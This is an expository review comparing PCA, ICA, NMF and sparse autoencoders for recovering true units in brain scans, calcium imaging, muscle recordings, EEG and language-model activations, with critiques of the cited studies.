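Because the researchers used 165 known sounds, they could describe what each component responded to, test that description with scrambled and synthetic sounds, repeat the work in new people and look for the same preference in electrical recordings. Researchers could not run these tests on resting scans alone. A resting scan has no known stimuli to show what a component responds to, so it is hard to derive a prediction that could fail.

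### Food or colour?

In 2022, Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Nancy Kanwisher used a similar approach for vision and reported a highly selective response to food. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the studies that used NMF to find interpretable components. Two other groups had compared categories chosen in advance, without a decomposition, and found responses to food that overlap with responses to faces but are separable from them. The evidence that the brain responds to food therefore does not depend only on the non-negativity assumption.

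But food may also differ from other objects in colour, texture and shape, so a population that seems to prefer food could instead prefer certain colours. Testing it with grey pictures of food, and with pictures of other objects in the colours of food, would help to separate these explanations, as the synthetic sounds did for music.

### Thousands of visual patterns

In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman and colleagues tried to find and label visual components automatically. They used scans of eight people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs. They decomposed each visual region separately with PCA, NMF, ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and used single voxels as a baseline.

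They then scored how well each pattern matched each of about 1,300 concepts, such as "surfing" or "open mouth":

1. They ranked the photographs by the pattern's weight and kept the top 0.2%.
2. An AI model that processes both images and text had already judged which concepts applied to each photograph.
3. The score was the share of the top photographs that showed the concept, raised by up to a factor of two for rare concepts.

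A concept counted as interpretable if at least one pattern scored above 0.5 for it. For a rare concept, a pattern could reach that threshold even if only a quarter of its top photographs showed the concept.

The researchers also used another model to predict how each person would have responded to 120,000 photographs that none of them had seen. In the table, the left and middle columns show the average share of concepts that were interpretable across all eight people, first with measured responses only and then with predicted responses added. The right-hand column is for one person. There, the methods learned from both kinds of response, but only the measured responses counted towards the score:

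| | Measured only | Measured and predicted | Learned from both, scored on measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 3.2% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| PCA | 1.5% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| NMF | 1.5% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| ICA | 0.9% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SAE | 7.9% | 16.5% | 5.6% |

With measured responses alone, the SAE was far ahead, and ICA did worse than single voxels. Adding predicted responses brought ICA almost level with the SAE. In the right-hand column, ICA was clearly ahead, although combining several runs of each method narrowed the gap to 10.0% against 8.2%. The ranking therefore depends on how much data each method has and where the data come from.

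The SAE also had more chances to cover each concept, because one matching pattern is enough. In the same person, a single SAE produced 8,858 distinct interpretable patterns and ICA produced only 226, yet ICA's patterns covered slightly more concepts. SAE patterns were more compact in the brain, even though the algorithm had no information about voxel locations. Wasserman and colleagues consider this compactness biologically plausible.

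They also varied the SAE's sparsity penalty. With the largest dictionary, 25.0% of concepts were interpretable with the strongest penalty they tried and 18.2% with no penalty. These percentages come from the scores they used to choose their settings, so they are not directly comparable with the table. The figures suggest that sparsity helps but does not account for most of the SAE's success. The SAE without a penalty still made an assumption, because its weights were non-negative.

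### Patterns from the brain or from the prediction model?

The predicted responses outnumber the measured ones by about twelve to one, so the components may partly reflect how the prediction model works. For example, if the model uses a distinct feature for surfing to predict many voxels, ICA could recover that feature from the predicted responses even if no separate population in the brain responds to surfing.

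The scoring can hide this problem because it averages the results for measured and predicted responses. A pattern that scores 0.9 on predicted responses and 0.2 on measured ones gets 0.55 and counts as interpretable. Scoring the patterns on measured responses alone is a better check, and it lowered ICA's result from 18.1% to 10.4% in the one person tested.

But 10.4% is far above the 0.8% that ICA achieved in that person without predicted responses. The extra data therefore helped ICA find patterns that also pick out consistent photographs in real scans. This does not prove that the brain uses the same axes as the model, because the features of a model that predicts real responses well will correlate with those responses whether or not each feature has its own population of neurons.

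Agreement between people was also mixed. Wasserman and colleagues measured how much the interpretable concepts in each region overlapped between people, and compared this with the overlap when regions were assigned at random. For pairs of people, the overlap was 67–84%, but it was significantly higher than with random assignment in only two of nine regions. Across all eight people, it was 35–61%, and significantly higher in six regions.

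The labels can be ambiguous because photographs rarely show only one thing. The AI model gave one picture of a surfer the labels "surfing", "waves", "horizon" and "sunny day", among many others. A pattern with many such pictures near the top of its ranking could respond to any of these. The score also uses only the top 0.2% of the ranking, so it doesn't measure weaker responses to other scenes. Wasserman and colleagues say that targeted experiments will be needed to confirm the newly identified patterns.

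## How do the methods do where the true units are known?

Calcium imaging allows a more direct check than fMRI, because its units are single cells that researchers can see under a microscope. The cells contain a molecule that glows when calcium binds to it, and calcium rises in a neuron when it fires. A film of the tissue gives a table X with a row for each frame and a column for each pixel. In X = AS, each map should be the shape of one cell (its footprint), and each time course should be that cell's brightness. Footprints often overlap, because the film flattens a volume of tissue into a two-dimensional image.

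### Finding cells with PCA and ICA

*Automated analysis of cellular signals from large-scale calcium imaging data* (Mukamel, Nimmerjahn and Schnitzer, 2009) introduced an automatic way to find the cells. As with fMRI, PCA first reduces the data table and ICA then rotates the remaining components. According to *Review on data analysis methods for mesoscale neural imaging in vivo*, a component from PCA alone may mix several cells, and ICA is better at isolating single cells.

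This version of ICA searches for components with high skewness, the average cube of the standardised values. A cell that is dark in most frames and bright in a few has a strongly skewed time course. Mixing two independent, equally skewed time courses in equal parts lowers the skewness by about 30%, so the most skewed components tend to contain one cell each. Researchers still check the results by eye, and in *Deconstruction of Vermal Cerebellum in Ramp Locomotion in Mice* they inspected every component's footprint and time course without knowing which experimental condition the film came from.

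*Diving into the brain*, a review of deep-brain imaging, notes that the procedure cannot identify cells whose activity is synchronised or that occupy the same pixels. Synchronised cells violate the independence assumption. Shared pixels cause problems even when the cells are independent, because real films contain noise.

Suppose pixel 1 shows only cell A, pixel 3 shows only cell B, and pixel 2 shows both. The footprints are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The cells' time courses are independent with variance 1, and each pixel adds its own noise, also with variance 1. Once PCA has reduced the data to two components, only one pair of formulas separates the cells completely:

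trace A = (2 × pixel 1 + pixel 2 − pixel 3) / 3

trace B = (2 × pixel 3 + pixel 2 − pixel 1) / 3

Cell B cancels out of trace A because it adds as much through pixel 2 as it subtracts through pixel 3. But both traces contain noise from the same three pixels, partly with opposite signs, which gives them a correlation of −0.2. ICA's outputs must be uncorrelated, so it can't return these two traces. Instead, it mixes about 10% of each trace into the other, so trace A rises slightly whenever cell B fires.

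### Adding what biologists know about cells

Pnevmatikakis, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Denoising, Deconvolution, and Demixing of Calcium Imaging Data*, replaced independence with constraints that describe cells and calcium. As in ordinary NMF, footprints and traces can't be negative. The method also favours small footprints, and each trace has to rise and decay as calcium does. In the simplest version, the calcium level c in frame t is

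c(t) = γ c(t − 1) + s(t), with s(t) ≥ 0,

where s is the cell's firing and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate of decay. If γ is 0.9, a burst that raises the calcium to 1 leaves 0.9 in the next frame and 0.81 in the one after. A sudden drop from 1 to 0.5 would require negative firing, so the algorithm treats it as noise. Among the firing patterns that fit the trace to within the estimated noise, it chooses the sparsest.

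They compared this constrained NMF with plain NMF and with the PCA and ICA procedure on a simulated film of two heavily overlapping cells. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true firing:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained NMF | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Plain NMF | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| PCA, then ICA | 0.766 | 0.755 |

PCA and ICA gave footprints that were too small. They assigned some shared pixels to only one cell and ignored many pixels where both cells were bright. As a result, each trace contained some of the other cell's activity, and it was noisier because it came from fewer pixels. Plain NMF found the full footprints, but its traces were noisy and also mixed the two cells' activity.

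In another simulation, with ten cells and noise 1.5 times as large as the average activity, the PCA and ICA procedure sometimes split one cell into two, and plain NMF sometimes combined cells that didn't overlap. Constrained NMF stayed accurate at noise levels where the other two methods failed. It had an advantage because the artificial cells had the properties it assumes. But those assumptions are based on what biologists know about real cells, so the test is only partly circular.

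Pnevmatikakis and colleagues also tested the calcium equation on 207 real motor neurons, which they stimulated to fire at known times. In their example neuron, the estimated firing had a frame-by-frame correlation of only 0.34 with the stimulation times. A slower method that also refined the decay rate reached 0.51. During strong bursts, the signal did not add up as the equation requires, but allowing for this did not significantly improve the estimates. The equation is therefore only approximately right, and separating two cells is easier than recovering exactly when they fired.

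Real films lack a complete list of cells, so comparisons on them are less certain. In a film of a whole zebrafish brain, the PCA and ICA procedure found bright, well-separated cells but missed many faint ones. It returned several thousand fewer good components than constrained NMF, but the researchers judged quality largely by eye. They dropped the calcium equation for this film because the frames were almost half a second apart, too far apart to show the details of the firing. For films of dendrites, the long branches of neurons, they dropped the preference for compact shapes as well and relied on sparsity.

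*Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals from microendoscopic video data* adapts constrained NMF to films taken through a tiny lens in the brain. For real recordings, it calculates a score by dividing the power of a denoised trace by the power of the removed noise. Cleaner traces score higher, but a trace that mixes two cells can also be clean, so a high score doesn't show that the method separated the cells.

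### Muscles that work in groups

Many researchers think that the nervous system controls muscles in groups, called synergies, and activates the muscles in each group in fixed proportions. The model is again X = AS, with muscles in place of voxels and synergies in place of maps. Muscle activity can't be negative, so NMF is a natural choice.

In 2006 Matthew Tresch, Vincent Cheung and Andrea d'Avella built artificial muscle recordings from synergies they had chosen, then tested which methods recovered those synergies. PCA generally did worst. Factor analysis, which resembles PCA but allows each muscle its own amount of noise, did better when they followed it with a rotation that favours a few large weights, and it then generally matched NMF and ICA.

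ICA did very well when the noise had a constant size. It did worse when the noise grew with the muscle activity, and when different synergies tended to be active together, which violates its independence assumption. NMF did well across these conditions. Running ICA only on the components that PCA kept was among the best approaches.

On real recordings, factor analysis, NMF and this combination of PCA and ICA found very similar synergies. Tresch and colleagues took this, together with the simulations, as evidence that the synergies were not artefacts of one algorithm. But it doesn't show that the nervous system uses synergies, because several algorithms can find the same patterns even when those patterns have another cause. *Evaluation of Matrix Factorisation Approaches for Muscle Synergy Extraction* (2018) notes that real recordings provide "no ground truth", and instead scores the methods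 by how well their synergies identify wrist movements.

*Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?* demonstrates another possible cause. The researchers calculated the optimal activity of 13 simulated muscles for pulling in many directions, without building that activity from synergies. A decomposition still found four synergies that accounted for about 90% of the variance when all the directions lay in a plane, and nine that did so in three dimensions. Similar directions need similar muscle activity, so a few patterns can describe many pulls. The number of synergies reflected the variety of the tasks.

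*The number and choice of muscles impact the results of muscle synergy analyses* used a simulated arm with 30 muscles pulling in 1,000 directions. The synergies that NMF returns also depend on which muscles researchers record and how many, even though the control of the arm stays the same.

### Single sources in the head

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and the physics of the recording supports treating them as a linear mixture of sources. Currents from active brain tissue spread through the head almost instantly, and their voltages add up at each electrode. How strongly a source affects each electrode depends on the source's position and orientation and on the conductivity of the tissue between them. If these stay fixed, each source contributes one fixed scalp map multiplied by its time course, as X = AS requires.

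*Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) also used physics to judge the components. When neurons in a small patch of cortex are active together, their voltage pattern on the scalp is nearly that of a single dipole, a source with a positive and a negative end. Delorme and colleagues ran 22 methods on recordings of 13 people doing a memory task, each with 71 channels and about 300,000 time points. They counted the components for which a single dipole explained more than 90% of the variance in the scalp map.

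They also measured how much mutual information each method removed, meaning how much less the component time courses revealed about one another than the original channels did. These are some of the results:

| Method | Dipole-like components | Mutual information removed (kilobits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 48.6% | 43.12 |
| Extended Infomax | 43.8% | 43.02 |
| FastICA | 35.5% | 42.71 |
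| SOBI | 24.5% | 42.51 |
| PCA | 4.4% | 41.86 |

AMICA is a form of ICA that fits each time course's distribution separately instead of assuming its shape. SOBI uses correlations between a signal and delayed copies of others. PCA removed 97% as much mutual information as AMICA but found less than a tenth as many dipole-like components. PCA's maps must be orthogonal, which forces many of them into checkerboard patterns that no single source would produce.

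Across 18 methods, those that removed more mutual information also found more dipole-like components. Under a stricter limit, where a dipole could leave no more than 5% of a component's variance unexplained, a straight-line fit between the two measures accounted for 96% of the differences between methods. None of the algorithms used the positions of the electrodes, so a match with a dipole is separate evidence for the components.

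However, a dipole-like map does not prove that a component is a brain source, because eye movements and scalp muscles can produce such maps too. Sphering, a form of whitening that keeps each component centred on one electrode, scored 87%, because a map with a single peak resembles a dipole just below the scalp. Delorme and colleagues left sphering out of further comparisons because its time courses correlated poorly with those from the ICA algorithms.

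They also left out three ICA methods, saying that these removed less mutual information than sphering, but six of the methods they kept, including PCA, also removed less than sphering. One of the excluded methods, ERICA, removed the least mutual information and still gave 39.7% dipole-like components, so including it would have weakened the linear relationship. The choice of participants may also have strengthened the relationship. The researchers picked 14 of 23 people after looking at the quality of earlier ICA results, although they deliberately included seven with poorer results, and they later dropped one person. The relationship was weaker within individual recordings, but it was positive in 12 of the 13.

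### Constraints from biology and physics

In these tests, the methods usually recovered the true units better when their constraints described how the data arose than when the constraints were just convenient. PCA requires orthogonality, which gives it a simple solution, but there is no reason to expect cells, synergies or scalp maps to be orthogonal, and PCA recovered all three poorly. ICA recovered synergies well, except when the researchers made the synergies' activity correlated. Pnevmatikakis and colleagues improved on plain NMF by adding constraints based on how calcium behaves and how cells are shaped, and they dropped each constraint where it didn't suit the recording.

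Even a true constraint, such as fluorescence never being negative, can leave many possible answers. Plain NMF uses this constraint, but it was only slightly better than the PCA and ICA procedure on one of the overlapping cells and slightly worse on the other. A constraint also doesn't have to be exactly true to be useful, since constrained NMF separated cells well with an equation that real bursts violate. Nor is a realistic constraint always necessary, because factor analysis recovered synergies about as well as NMF without requiring anything to be non-negative.

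fMRI lacks several of the conditions that helped here. EEG electrodes record mixtures because voltages spread through the head. A voxel mainly reflects the blood in and around its own tissue, so the claim that its signal is a sum of network signals is a hypothesis about the brain, with much less support from the physics of the scanner. Blood steal can even make activity in one region lower the signal in another.

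Researchers also don't know what the map of a real network should look like. A cell has a compact footprint and a small patch of cortex has a dipole-like scalp map, but a brain network can include distant regions and be almost any size, so researchers can't reject a map based on its shape alone.

Like the calcium signal, the BOLD response has a known rise and fall. Its shape can help to remove noise, but as Harrison and colleagues pointed out, it can't separate one network from another. With calcium, constrained NMF also assumes that a cell's firing is never negative and usually sparse. Mixing two cells' firing generally makes it less sparse or partly negative, so these assumptions help to choose between rotations. They may not hold for a voxel, where the combined activity of thousands of neurons can fall below its baseline and need not be sparse.

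The anatomical argument for independence in EEG doesn't apply to fMRI either. Delorme and colleagues expect separate patches of cortex to have nearly independent time courses because connections shorter than a tenth of a millimetre are far denser than long ones. But fMRI researchers look for networks of distant regions whose activity rises and falls together. Spatial ICA also requires independent maps rather than independent time courses, and sparse long-range connections give no reason to expect the maps to be independent.

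## Do PCA, ICA and NMF find the features of artificial neural networks?

Network activations have neither the blur nor the shortage of samples that hamper fMRI. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of PCA on networks back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used it to follow how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed sentences word by word. The units that researchers look for today are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually take these features to be directions in activation space. But a network may have more features than dimensions, and then PCA and standard ICA cannot find them all, however much data there is.

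### Three features in two dimensions

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a possible reason, called superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. An active feature then also registers partly along the directions of features it overlaps with. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once.

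PCA's components are at right angles to one another, so PCA can't return more of them than the data has dimensions. Standard ICA has the same limit because it rotates the axes of the whitened data.

Take a layer with two dimensions and three features. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1), and feature 3 lies halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). Each is off for most inputs, and they switch on independently and equally often. If each has variance 1, the covariance matrix is

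C = [1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5],

and its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For ICA, we whiten the data and choose the rotation with the highest kurtosis. The table shows how much each component's score changes when one feature switches on, leaving out a common scale factor for ICA:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, first component | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| PCA, second component | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
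| ICA, first component | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| ICA, second component | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

PCA's first component points along feature 3, but it also responds strongly to the other two. ICA does better, since each of its components mostly follows one feature, but feature 3 has no component of its own. It appears as a half-strength response in both components, so an analyst could easily mistake it for a weak case of feature 1 or 2.

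### How a sparse autoencoder gets past the limit

An SAE can have as many directions as the researcher wants. For an activation x, the version that Cunningham and colleagues used computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc,

where each row of M is one direction in the dictionary, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list c gives the strength of each direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In terms of X = AS, c is one row of A and M is S. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

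‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …),

which is the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths. Every row of M has length 1, which fixes the scale. A later design, TopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit and keeps only the k largest strengths.

Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions from the example, and only feature 3 is on, with strength 1. The activation is then (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can reproduce it exactly with feature 3 alone, at a penalty of 1, or with 0.71 each of features 1 and 2, at a penalty of 1.41. The correct solution, feature 3 alone, therefore has the lower penalty.

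But if features 1 and 2 are both on with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1), which is also 1.41 times feature 3. The penalty is 2 for using features 1 and 2 and only 1.41 for using feature 3, so it favours the wrong answer. This error is rare if the two features are independent and each is on for 1% of inputs, because both are then on for only one input in 10,000, but it is common if they usually occur together. SAEs therefore rely on the assumption that only a few features are active for each input. This differs from the sparsity that fMRI researchers usually look for, in which each map covers few voxels.

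ICA of activations assumes instead that the strengths are independent. It corresponds to temporal ICA of scans, with tokens in place of time points.

### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models called Pythia. They compared 150 SAE features with 150 each of single neurons, random directions, PCA components and ICA components. To score a feature, they gave a language model passages in which the feature was active and had it write a short description. The same model then used this description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

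The SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were only about as easy to explain as the ICA components. In the final layer they scored little better than the other methods. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. Among the first five features of one dictionary, a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that the model described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

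They also tested the features by intervention. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", after an earlier sentence had introduced Alice and Bob. The researchers replaced the values of selected features with values from a sentence about someone else, such as Vanessa, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards its predictions for that sentence. They needed to change fewer SAE features than PCA components for the same effect. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity and not from a larger dictionary alone. They did not run this test on ICA.

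For several years this comparison was the main evidence that SAEs were better than ICA for language models. But ICA was at a disadvantage. The algorithm converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to about four million activations, fewer than they used for the SAEs.

### A few huge activations

Very large activations cause a further problem for PCA in language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies these activations, which are far larger than the rest but occur in only a few dimensions and at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce them, and they turn those tokens into "attention sinks", which later tokens attend to largely regardless of content.

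A little arithmetic shows why PCA is so sensitive to them. Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions, each with variance 1, and that 1% of tokens have an extra 1,000 along one direction. The variance this adds is

0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900,

while the other 767 dimensions together have a variance of 767. The first principal component (PC1) therefore accounts for 93% of the variance, although it barely distinguishes between the remaining 99% of tokens.

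Real models are similar. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2, it accounted for about 97%, though only 1.4% of tokens had unusually large activations. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which also has massive activations at other positions, the share fell only to 99.7%.

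PC1 is a real source in these models, and perhaps even a unit, because attention sinks have a role in how the network works. But PC1 carries little information about the text. Keeping only PC1 in GPT-2 would explain 97% of the variance while discarding nearly everything the model represents about the words.

Delisle and Tan therefore set PC1 aside and compared how well PCA and SAEs reconstructed the rest. Each method could use 64 values per token. In one version of PCA, these were the next 64 components for every token. In the other, they were the 64 largest for that token. The table shows the share of the remaining variance that each method left unexplained:

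| | PCA, same 64 for every token | PCA, largest 64 for each token | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |

The SAEs fit clearly better than PCA, and the right-hand PCA column shows that choosing different components for each token explains only part of their lead. The SAEs also had more directions to choose from, 3,072 in GPT-2 against 768 for PCA. We would expect the SAEs to fit better if the layer contains more features than dimensions and each token uses few of them. But their better fit doesn't show that they found those features, because earlier simulations showed that an SAE can fit well without finding the true patterns.

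### Fitting ICA to a language model

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard software fits ICA poorly to language models. They cite the 2023 baseline as an example of an unoptimised fit. Their version of FastICA runs on graphics processors and adds three steps.

Before centring and whitening, they divide each activation by its length, so that no token can dominate. In the example with 768 dimensions, this reduces the share of variance along the extreme direction from 93% to about 1%. However, it also discards the information in the length.

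They also relax the rule for accepting a fit. FastICA normally runs until every component has almost stopped changing between steps. In a layer with hundreds of components, a few that keep oscillating can make the whole fit fail. Liu and Han accept a layer if 95% of its components have settled, and they mark the rest as unstable. If a layer fails this test, they halve the number of components and try again.

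With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the number of layers they could accept rose from two to ten:

| | Raw activations | Activations divided by their length |
|---|---|---|
| Every component must settle | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of components must settle | 6 | 10 |

Part of this rise comes from accepting fits that would previously have failed. The benefit of dividing by length varied, and with 100,000 activations and the strict rule, seven layers passed with or without the division. Liu and Han do not report how well runs from different starting points agree, so a component that has settled may not be reproducible.

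They then measured the excess kurtosis of directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Random directions were nearly Gaussian, those of publicly available SAEs were clearly non-Gaussian, and ICA's were the most non-Gaussian. ICA's result was expected because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. But the SAEs were not trained to find such directions, so their result suggests that the two methods pick up some of the same structure, much as ICA and sparse methods do on brain scans.

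### Labelling 150 components

To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han randomly drew 50 settled components from each of the three models. For each one, an annotator read the highest-scoring passages, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test it. One component seemed to respond to video game language. It scored 16.4 on a sentence about a tank that "does not kite" and healers who get overwhelmed, and −0.3 on a matching sentence about a manager who does not delegate and an overwhelmed team.

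Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence, eight with medium confidence and seven with low confidence. The other eight remained unclear. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and the other six partly supported.

The audit was not blind. The second expert saw each label before writing the sentences to test it. Someone who starts from the label "gaming language" is likely to try gaming sentences and may never try text that would reveal a different meaning. A stricter test would have the second expert label each component without seeing the first label, and then compare the two labels.

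The audit's annotators also did not label random directions, PCA components or SAE features by the same procedure, so we can't tell how far above the baseline 127 out of 150 is. People are good at finding a theme in a list of passages, and an annotator who can revise a label after each test might find one for many kinds of direction. The audit's control sentences provide some protection against this, because a label has to predict which new sentences will score highly. But a label can pass that test even if the component is a mixture of two features.

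The labels were also often simple. Of the 150 components, 54 responded mainly to particular words, such as "after" or "very", and another 11 to surface form, such as words containing a certain letter. Others responded to more complex features, such as a reference back to one of two alternatives, or language about study protocols.

Liu and Han measured this simplicity by cutting off the preceding text and counting the tokens a component needed to stay among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The components that best satisfy ICA's criterion therefore often detect single words or short phrases. These are easy to label, but an analyst could find many of them by searching for the word or phrase.

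Other components stayed active for longer, across related words. A financial component in GPT-2 was close to zero throughout a sentence about a library, but stayed active over the words "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in another sentence. SAE features on the same sentence mostly peaked at one token or a short span. ICA may have found a broader feature, or it may have merged several narrow ones because it had too few components to separate them. The example with three features shows how such a merger could happen.

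### Predicting topics and changing them

Two tests from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, don't depend on labels. In the first, sparse probing, a simple classifier uses only a few components to identify a property of a text, such as whether a news article belongs to the "World" section. The procedure picks the components whose average values differ most between texts with the property and texts without it. Since the classifier uses only a few components, its accuracy depends on the choice of axes.

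On average over eight data sets, ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. This is good evidence that looking for non-Gaussian directions is more useful than looking for high-variance ones. Liu and Han also tried SAEs with smaller dictionaries on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and these did worse than ICA. So the ease of searching a small set of components can't fully explain ICA's result.

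In the second test, targeted probe perturbation, researchers set the components most associated with one class to zero and check the effect on classifiers for all the classes. A method does well if the classifier for the chosen class gets much worse while the others hardly change. ICA beat the public SAEs when a small or medium number of components were removed, but with larger numbers the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. Removing 100 components takes away 13% of a full ICA basis in GPT-2 but well under 1% of an SAE dictionary with tens of thousands of features, so removing the same number is a much bigger intervention for ICA.

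Liu and Han caution against relying on this second test alone, because other work has found it sensitive to its settings. The test also measures changes in classifiers trained on the activations, which may not match changes in what the model writes. They didn't apply it to PCA, so it can't show whether ICA's axes are better than PCA's for intervention.

These results weaken the 2023 conclusion but do not directly overturn it, because Liu and Han used different models and measures and did not repeat the automatic scoring with their improved fit. Their results do show that a method limited to one component per dimension can compete with SAEs on practical tests.

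### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han also found the SAE direction closest to it, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most overlaps were moderate. They give examples from the audited components:

| | Lowest overlap | Median overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
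| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some overlap would occur by chance because an SAE has so many directions. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,000 random directions to a component would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. The median component's cosine of 0.43 is far higher, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, so most components are not copies of an SAE feature. The lowest component is no closer to the SAE than a random direction.

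Liu and Han also checked whether the closest SAE feature was active on the token where the ICA component scored highest. It was active in all six examples with median or high overlap and in none of the three with low overlap. Agreement between methods with different assumptions is useful outside evidence, as it was for the default mode network, but here it supports only the components with higher overlap.

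Comparing ICA components with SAE features can also correct mistaken labels. A public website described one SAE feature in Gemma as positive affirmations and encouragement, while the annotators had labelled the matching ICA component as narratives centred on women. The SAE feature scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese. It scored 77 when the researchers changed the woman to a man, and about 41 on a sentence about a man passionate about cars, football and video games. We would not expect these differences if the website's label were right.

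### NMF on images, text and satellite data

NMF suits many image-recognition networks because their neurons output only zero or positive values. In 2018, Chris Olah and colleagues used it to group neurons that were active together in such a network, so that people could inspect a few groups instead of hundreds of separate neurons. But they had to choose the number of groups themselves, as researchers do in fMRI studies.

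In 2025, Or Shafran, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva applied semi-NMF to layers of the language models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Semi-NMF alone has infinitely many solutions, so they also made each pattern a combination of a small number of neurons. They reported that the resulting features were better than SAE features at steering what the models wrote. This is evidence from intervention, but it doesn't rule out that other solutions would have worked too.

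*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) directly compares PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs on a different kind of network. The two models it studies, AlphaEarth and Tessera, summarise a year of satellite images as a list of numbers for every 10-metre square of land. AlphaEarth uses 64 numbers and Tessera uses 128. With the same number of active components per square, all three SAE designs reconstructed these lists better than PCA, ICA or NMF.

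The comparison gave the SAEs a considerable advantage. When the limit was 16, PCA used its first 16 components for every square, and ICA and NMF also had only 16 components in total. An SAE could use a different 16 of its roughly 1,000 directions for each square. PCA and ICA also reconstruct equally well if ICA only rotates the first 16 principal components, so reconstruction can't be used to choose between them.

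Benson and colleagues also compared each SAE feature with maps of land cover, sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. In AlphaEarth, 88% of SAE features matched at most one group, while the original dimensions matched a median of 12. This is not strong evidence that the SAE separates concepts, because the 88% includes features that matched no group at all, and most of the features were of this kind.

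### Testing sparse autoencoders in the same way

The SAE features also need to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recurred between two training runs on Llama-3-8B. In their own experiments, Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if another run contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Roughly half to two thirds of the features met this standard in most of their models.

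Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In seven of ten models, the more important features were less reproducible. In GPT-2, 47% of all features recurred in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did.

Massive activations were the cause. An SAE can reproduce PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and partly sideways, as long as the sideways parts cancel. Suppose two features lie 75 degrees on either side of PC1 and combine to give a signal of size a. Removing only one leaves a squared error of 3.7a², compared with a² for removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's sideways part. Each feature therefore seems very important when researchers remove it alone. But any sideways direction would have worked equally well, so the next training run produces a different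 pair. Q creates the same ambiguity in X = AS, and the TopK limit does not remove it.

A penalty on the strengths does remove much of it, because the two features need strengths that add up to 3.9a, while a single feature along PC1 needs only a. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%. Reconstruction and the number of active features barely changed, so the score for fit would not have shown which version was more reproducible.

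Another solution was to remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In models whose most important features had been less reproducible than average, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved the choice of features for intervention. The researchers tried to make a model switch between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. With the original ranking, the success rate was zero in both Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. Removing PC1 raised it to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B but only 7% in GPT-2.

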